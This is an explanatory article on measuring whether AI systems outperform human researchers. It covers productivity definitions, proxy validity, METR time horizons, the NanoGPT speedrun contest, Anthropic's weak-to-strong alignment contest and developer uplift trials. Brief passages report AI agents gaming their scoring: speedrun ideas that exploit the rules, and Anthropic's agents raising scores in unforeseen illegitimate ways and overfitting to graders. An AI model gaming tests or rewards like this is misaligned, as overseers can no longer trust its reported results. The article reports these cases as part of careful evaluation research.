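# Measuring the research productivity of AI systems, and whether economic output is evidence of it

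## What "outperforming human researchers" can mean

Research productivity is the amount of research output that a given input yields. The input may be researchers, hours or money, and the output may be proofs, patents, new drugs or denser computer chips. Economists have measured research productivity for decades, mainly to explain economic growth rates. The idea gained a second use in the 2020s, when companies began to build AI systems that carry out parts of research, from searching the literature to writing code and drafting proofs, and people began to ask whether these systems do the work better than human researchers.

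In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a 2026 essay on biomedical research, Blekhman collects several very large claims. One is that Kosmos, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, does six months of research in a day, a figure based on estimates by early users. Another is a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman expects no such acceleration soon, because grants, ethics approvals and the breeding of laboratory mice take as long as they ever did. He and the people making these claims are partly talking about different quantities, since a system could do six months of reading and data analysis in a day while the field as a whole progressed no faster.

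### Output divided by input

A precise definition of research productivity comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat the growth of some outcome, such as national income or crop yields, as the product of two numbers: how many researchers work on it, and how much growth each of them yields. Turned around, this gives:

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome ÷ effective number of researchers

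Bloom and colleagues count "effective" researchers because laboratories buy equipment as well as labour, and because researchers differ in talent. They divide total research spending by the average income of a college graduate (in practice, of American men with at least a bachelor's degree). If such a graduate earns $100,000, then $1 million of spending counts as ten researchers, whatever the laboratory bought with it, including computing power. A laboratory that doubles its rate of progress by quadrupling its spending has therefore halved its research productivity, even if all its staff feel they are working faster.

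Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35% a year. While that growth rate held steady, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity that year was 35% ÷ 1, or 35% growth per unit of effort. In 2014 it was 35% ÷ 18, or a little under 2%. Productivity had fallen to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in research effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

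The figure of 18 depends heavily on whose spending counts as research on chip density. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues find that productivity falls by a factor of 8 when they weight each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and by a factor of 352 when they include only the chip makers Intel and AMD. A preliminary draft from January 2017, written before they had settled their method, gave a factor of 75. Every version shows a large decline, but the exact number is unreliable.

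A deeper objection is that a constant percentage increase may not be a constant amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* column on the paper counted about 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds some 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. If output means transistors added, research productivity, or output per researcher, has risen more than a millionfold since 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their unit of ideas a convenient definition and remarking that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

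Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used patents as another measure of output. They linked patents to census records for American firms and divided the number of patents by research spending. Across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat and research spending tripled. They object that Bloom and colleagues assume ideas turn into growth one for one, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or market structure, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and perhaps not the ones that matter most. American research productivity over the same decades therefore appears to have either fallen steeply or risen modestly, depending on how output is measured. The measured productivity of an AI system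 will likewise depend on whether its output is counted in theorems, papers or dollars.

### Ability, productivity, contribution and value

Four properties of an AI system tend to run together in this debate.

Ability is what the system can do at all under stated conditions. Even this is hard to observe. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses the work of the cognitive scientist Firestone, who separates performance from competence: a system or a person may do badly on a task because of how the experimenter presented it.

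Productivity is output per unit of input. A system that finds a proof of a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, at a cost above a mathematician's yearly salary, can prove it but has very low productivity.

Counterfactual contribution is what people achieved with the system minus what they would have achieved without it. If a rival team would have found the same molecule a month later, the contribution is one month. For a whole project, Blekhman gives the arithmetic that engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 days of a 100-day project, and AI does this work 100 times faster. Those 5 days shrink to about an hour, but the project still takes about 95 days, a saving of less than 5%.

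Value is the benefit a result brings. It varies enormously between results that took equal effort. The share of that value the discoverer collects, which economists call appropriability, also varies.

None of the four guarantees another. A slow and expensive system may make a large contribution if it finds things that no human would have looked for. If it finds what researchers were about to find anyway, it may contribute almost nothing, even if it is fast and cheap. Google DeepMind (2026) applies part of this separation in a proposal for classifying AI-assisted mathematics, which grades the significance of a result and the degree of AI contribution on separate scales. This avoids treating a trivial theorem as major because a machine proved it alone, or treating a major theorem as a major achievement of automation when the machine helped only a little.

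### Better than whom, at what, and at what price

"Outperforms human researchers" also leaves out most of what a comparison needs: the comparison group, the unit, the scope of the work and the amount of human help.

Whether an AI system outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That is a sensible baseline for general human abilities but a very low one for research, since most such adults could not begin a research project in physics. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar. They define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly as an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A system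 could meet the first standard years before the second. Competition results also depend on the human comparison group. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* points out that the score for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, depends only on how the human contestants did. If a year's problems happen to be hard for teenagers and easy for machines, gold becomes easier for machines to win.

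The unit of measurement matters just as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon of eight hours at 50% means that the system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It does not mean that the system works for eight hours, or that it is cheaper than the person. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* adds the condition that the system must finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human, so its measure concerns productivity and not only ability.

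*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research and development of AI systems into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, which sits in the middle of that sequence. A system may beat every human engineer at writing the code for an experiment yet be unable to identify which experiments are worth the computing time. Choosing the problem is the part of research that tests cover least, and many scientists would say it separates good researchers from competent ones.

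Human help is the easiest of these to hide. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in 2025 that the measured capability of an AI tool can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on its resources, the assistance it gets and how its users report the results. He used the Olympiad as an example. Contestants work with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days and may not talk to each other or to their team leader. AI systems often worked under looser rules. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* described models that generate many solutions and submit the one they grade highest, much as if several students worked separately and handed in only their best answer. The organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether a human had stepped in. Making many attempts is a legitimate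 way to find out what AI can produce, but it makes a comparison between one machine and one student unfair.

The choice of unit alone can determine whether an AI system counts as outperforming human researchers. In a hypothetical case, a software company wants faster versions of its most common routines. Five engineers each spend 400 hours on this, and an AI system works separately on the same routines. The company confirms every result from both.

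| | Five engineers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Confirmed improvements | 10 | 30 |
| Improvements per 100 hours | 0.5 | 6 |
| Cost per improvement | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The AI system produces three times as many improvements as the engineers in total and twelve times as many per hour, but fewer per dollar. A company with a deadline and plenty of money would do better to use the AI system. A company with only $200,000 would do better to hire the engineers, because the same sum would buy only six or seven improvements from the AI system if its output is proportional to spending.

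Small changes to the example overturn even these results. If the price of computing halves, the AI system's cost per improvement falls to $15,000 and it also outperforms the engineers per dollar, though its ability has not changed. If the system is 40 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) working at once, it used 20,000 agent-hours, and each agent was slower than each engineer. If the engineers, who would have done their work anyway, also found 8 of the AI system's 30 improvements, the system's counterfactual contribution is 22 improvements, at about $41,000 each. And if one of the two improvements that only the engineers found speeds up the company's entire service, the humans may have produced most of the value.

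### Proxies and their validity

In practice, nobody has a set of confirmed results that are all of one kind. People instead measure a proxy, which is a substitute such as a test score, a number of papers or a company's sales. A proxy is valid to the degree that it tracks what people use it to show.

Psychologists developed the theory of test validity in the twentieth century, because they also wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on a classic 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which says that the question of validity arises whenever a test is meant to capture a quality that can't be measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists the main checks. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure.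 Its scores should also agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and agree less with those of tests of something different.

Professional exams don't test much of the work that professionals do. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. The exam works reasonably well for humans because a person who can pass it usually has other abilities that a lawyer needs. An AI system may pass without having those abilities, so the exam can be a valid proxy for people but not for machines. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 AI tests, found a problem that is visible only when tests are compared. Model rankings on one measure of social bias matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings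 on other bias tests. A developer who raised a model's score on that measure may only have improved its reasoning.

Proxies for research are weaker still. According to *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, a 2025 survey of AI systems for science, developers often reported results on 3 to 20 examples, and hardly any two teams used the same measure. The developers of Kosmos estimated that a typical run equalled about 4.1 months of expert work, based on the roughly 42,000 lines of code it wrote and 1,500 papers it read. These figures measure effort, and a human researcher could read 1,500 papers without discovering anything. The developers also had experts check 102 statements from the system's reports, and the experts found 79.4% of them accurate. That is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the statements were worth making.

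Even a good proxy may not stay good. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships that monetary policy relied on tended to collapse once the authorities tried to exploit them. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure loses its worth when it becomes a target. A proxy tracks quality as long as raising quality is the easiest way to raise the proxy. When people have a reason to raise the number and an easier way to do it, they take it.

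Blekhman thinks that the number of publications was never a good measure of scientific productivity, and that AI makes it worse by making papers easier to produce without making knowledge easier to produce. Imagine a department that used to publish 10 papers a year, 2 of which held a real finding. With AI it publishes 40, 3 of which do. Anyone who still assumes one finding for every five papers will credit the department with 8 findings instead of 3.

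Chan and colleagues conclude that no single measure of research automation is good enough, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the group behind AI 2027, for example, uses three proxies to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. Time horizon is the easiest to measure, but nobody knows what length of task would correspond to the milestone. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers who use it, has a clearer threshold, but its present value is less certain, with estimates ranging from barely above 1 to about 4. Company revenue is public enough to track, but it is only loosely related to coding ability. The forecast gives uplift the most weight, which puts validity ahead of precision.

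### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

Combining unlike measures requires a common scale for the strength of evidence. Probability theory provides one, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that an AI system outperforms expert humans at a certain kind of research. The system then beats a panel of experts on new problems, as scored by judges who do not know whose work they are reading. Assume this result had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so the reader should now give the claim a probability of about 43%.

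Suppose instead the news was that the system had written a thousand papers. That is very likely if the claim is true, say 90%, but it is also likely if the claim is false, say 80%, because papers have become easy to produce. The ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, so the reader's probability for the claim rises from 20% to 22%. People go wrong here by asking only whether the evidence fits the claim, when a thousand papers would be nearly as likely if the claim were false.

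The same rule applies to missing evidence, which counts heavily against a claim only when the claim, if true, would make that evidence likely. A loss in the blind contest would have had a 40% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The ratio is one half, so the reader's confidence in the claim would have dropped from 20% to 11%.

The ratio also depends on how the claim is read. A system with unlimited computing power might have a 60% chance of winning the contest if it also beats experts per dollar, and a 50% chance if it does not. The ratio for the per-dollar reading is then only 1.2, so a win raises the probability that this reading is true from 20% to 23%.

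Ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent. Two separate wins with a ratio of 3 each would give 9 and raise the reader's probability from 20% to 69%. If the second contest reused the problems of the first, its result was nearly certain either way and adds almost nothing. Real cases usually fall somewhere between. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. The three data series come from different sources, but Kokotajlo had also guessed the key settings for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they expected.

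## Direct contests between AI systems and human researchers

One way to test whether an AI system does research better than people is to give both the same problem and compare the results. In a fair contest, both sides get the same instructions, tools, and budget in hours or dollars. The organisers fix the scoring rule before anyone starts, because otherwise they may choose, perhaps without noticing, a rule that favours the side they expected to win. They also pay specialists to serve as the human baseline, since volunteers may give up early and set the baseline too low.

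METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early contest of this kind. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, and a program scores each solution, so agents and human experts can work under the same limits. Agents did better than humans at small budgets and worse at large ones, as METR (2026) summarised in a July note. Organisers can therefore unintentionally decide the winner by choosing the time limit.

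Agents have since beaten human experts on several problems that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three cases: training small language models faster, using a weak model to train a stronger one, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. In July 2026, METR nevertheless thought the RE-Bench pattern still described agents well. Most other tests of AI research can't show whether the pattern holds, because they have no human baseline or give a human score at only one time budget, such as 8 or 40 hours.

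### Time horizons

METR's time horizon turns many small contests into one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

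log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes)

Suppose the best fit for some agent is a = 4 and b = 0.8. If a task takes a person 32 minutes, the log₂ of that time is 5, so the agent's log-odds of success are 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, or a 50% chance. This agent's 50% time horizon is therefore 32 minutes. Its chance of success falls to 31% on a 64-minute task and rises to 80% on a task of just under 10 minutes.

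The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and an agent may be much more predictable on any one of them. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates for later models are much longer and much less certain. METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate for the successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless advises against taking that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a person would need.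 Since May 2026 METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

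The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

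Tenfold increases in time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then increases steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

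A 12-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent outperforms an expert on 12-hour tasks. METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeeded at it, and the agent fails about half the time. The case for the agent is that it costs less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. If a program can check answers at almost no cost, an agent that needs two attempts on average costs about 6% as much as the person. Repeated attempts don't help on tasks the agent always fails.

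Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's time horizons far exceed what agents manage in real work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report a success rate of only 35% in October for agents on OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Naam attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes messier ones. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and adds that its human times are for newcomers to a project, who take longer than someone who already knows the code. A task rated at eight hours on METR's scale may therefore take a company's own researcher much less time, which would explain part of the gap.

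### The budget at which humans pull ahead

A time horizon does not specify the agent's budget. This matters little when an agent's results stop improving after a few dollars of spending, but a lot when they keep improving for thousands. In the July note, METR proposes a measure that includes the budget. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the humans for the same money below that amount, and less above it.

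Take a hypothetical program that a company wants to speed up. Human engineers make it 1% faster for every $2,500. The agent finds some improvements almost at once, but each further gain of 0.2 percentage points costs it twice as much in total:

| Total spent | Speedup by humans | Speedup by agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
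| $8,000 | 3.2% | 1.4% |

The curves cross at about $2,700, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A company can't get 1.2% by running the agent twice for $500. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks all the apples there, leaving none for a second run. People are slower, but they can also reach the higher branches.

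The company does best by paying for the agent until another dollar would buy as much from the engineers, and then switching to them. In this example, that point falls between $500 and $1,000. Switching there saves the company about $1,000, much less than one might expect from the $2,700 horizon. If an agent's curve never fell below the human one, the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this were true throughout the development of leading AI systems, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

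METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, in 82 successive records. METR (2026) had recommended such competitions in an April note because their long history gives some idea of how much human effort progress takes. The problem is also reasonably close to real AI development. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

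To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

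Six AI models then worked on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of computing. Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise, and their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

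The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two models' ideas and would have accepted roughly 70% of them. The rejected ideas included stopping training as soon as the model being trained reached the required standard, which exploits the rules more than it improves the method. Without the rejected ideas, about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's remained. The maintainer liked a few ideas very much, including GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and doubted that they would help with other models.

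At METR's price for human work, a 1.5% speedup is worth about $3,750, and the acceptable part of that speedup about $2,250. A run costing up to $10,000 was therefore poor value overall, although its first few thousand dollars achieved more than the same amount spent on human work. Experiments accounted for between 70% and 90% of the spending, and METR suspects that its own set-up encouraged waste.

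These results depend heavily on the human price, which is also the least certain number in the study:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure may be too low, because it leaves out what the contributors spent on computing, while the agents' bill includes it. It also leaves out time spent thinking and talking about ideas between records, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over the year. METR's estimate for all the contributors and all 82 records is only 1,650 hours. Both omissions make the agents look worse than they were. The starting record put the agents at a further disadvantage, since it already contained some improvements made by AI. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train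 their models on the speedrun, and if they do, the agents had already been trained on the task.

None of this changes the scale of the result much. METR estimates that the whole speedrun took about $250,000 of human labour, and the best agent contributed about as much as one or two ordinary human records. But METR tested agents working alone. A person using an agent may do better than either alone, and measuring that requires a different kind of experiment, called an uplift study.

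### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic ran a contest in which the AI side won by far more. The problem came from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers imitate that situation by letting a weak AI model teach a stronger one. The strong model tends to pick up the teacher's mistakes. The score is the share of the lost ability that a training method recovers:

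performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's full ability − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days. According to The Decoder, each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts. The copies recovered 97% after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

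The researchers and the agents probably differed less in cost than in hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, almost the same as the agents' cost, although the agents' cost includes training models.

The human baseline is limited because it comes from only two people working for one week. Another pair might have recovered 10% or 40%, and a single result isn't enough to estimate how much human teams vary. The researchers' progress was also measured at only one point, so it is unclear whether they would have kept improving. Yet the agents' lead was so large that a somewhat better pair would probably have lost too. The agents recovered 97%, so even a human team with unlimited time could have done little more than match them. Anthropic's result is good evidence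 that agents can search for a high score on a problem like this faster than a small team of specialists.

The result is much weaker evidence that the agents found a better way to supervise AI systems. According to The Decoder, the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the agents' methods in production. Agents that can check their score repeatedly tend to find whatever works on the particular models and data they are using. Anthropic reports that some also raised the score in illegitimate ways it had not foreseen. Human researchers overfit too, but two people can't try nearly as many things in a week.

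Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical where a program can grade the outcome, and that the hard part is now designing tests that agents can't beat by overfitting. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on several public tests for faults such as deception and flattery. A trick that works on one test is less likely to work on all, but people still chose what to measure.

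### Research questions without a score

The main objection to contests as evidence about research is that every contest described so far gave the agents a number to improve. Researchers usually have to decide for themselves what to measure, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an idea.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the objection with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, and had its authors grade the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data.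 Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running costs plus credit for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would reach at least a weak acceptance. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves, though most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ones.

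The agents struggled once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent much of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no solution existed. One grader called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

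No human researcher tried to answer the questions in six days, so this wasn't strictly a contest. Most would presumably have failed to write a paper fit for NeurIPS in that time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked for an answer to only one question from each paper, and that the graders objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time would not have fixed. The unspent money supports this reply. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

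The sample is only two questions, and the models are no longer the newest. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, ended in much the same way, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't fairly test Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

Even here, people had chosen the question. One of the new tasks in METR's November update comes closer to testing whether models can do that. Models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judge them. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Anthropic identified designing evaluations as the bottleneck once agents can do the rest of the work.

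How much this weakness matters depends on what the research consists of. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known metric, such as the cost of training a model. If most of it is the second kind, contests like the NanoGPT speedrun cover most of the work, and agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if they can't write a good paper on their own.

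## How much faster AI makes the people who use it

An agent that would lose a contest against a researcher may still save that researcher hours every day. This benefit is measured as uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output. Published estimates range from slightly below 1 to about 12. Some were made far more carefully than others, and they measure different things: the speed of a task, the value of a person's work or the progress of a whole team.

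When AI changes what people choose to do, its effect on their speed differs from its effect on the value of their work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth no more than 4 hours of ordinary research, the value uplift is 1, which means no gain.

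A team may also gain less than its members do, because work that one person finishes early often has to wait for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

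### METR's 2025 trial

To measure how much AI speeds up work, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. To estimate this, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 programmers in the trial contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

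Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

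Earlier trials had found large gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists one in which programmers finished 56% faster and a set of field experiments in which output rose by 26%. Becker and colleagues point out that the 56% figure comes from one simple exercise, building a basic web server, which resembles a lot of the text that AI models learn from. Experiments that count code or completed changes can mismeasure productivity because programmers with AI may write longer code or split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the tasks before random assignment.

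Sixteen people are a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add, and only 44% had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned that many were specific to this setting. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The trial therefore shows almost nothing about how fast programmers work with AI in late 2026. It does still show that experienced programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points, even just after finishing that work.

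### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval for the change in time: −38% to +9%), an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect.

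METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

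Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 1 hour, saving 26% of the 100 hours. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 10%.

Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took. A programmer might spend five minutes instructing an agent and then do unrelated work for an hour while it runs. That task took five minutes of attention but more than an hour by the clock, and someone running several agents at once may not know how to divide the day among tasks.

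METR has considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning each task separately. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Set exercises would be easier to run but would lack the realism that made the first trial persuasive. All these designs get harder to carry out as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

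METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings factors between 1.5 and 13. METR's researcher regards these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true uplift is substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to the agent, and the method counts all the hours a task would have taken by hand even if nobody needed the result, such as an unnecessary website.

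### What users report

Because trials have become difficult to run, most recent figures come from surveys. In early 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI increased the value of their work and, separately, how much it increased their speed. It asked about value in three ways, including how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2. The median for speed was higher, at 3, as one would expect if people use AI partly for work that was not worth doing before. When METR asked about value in different years, the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

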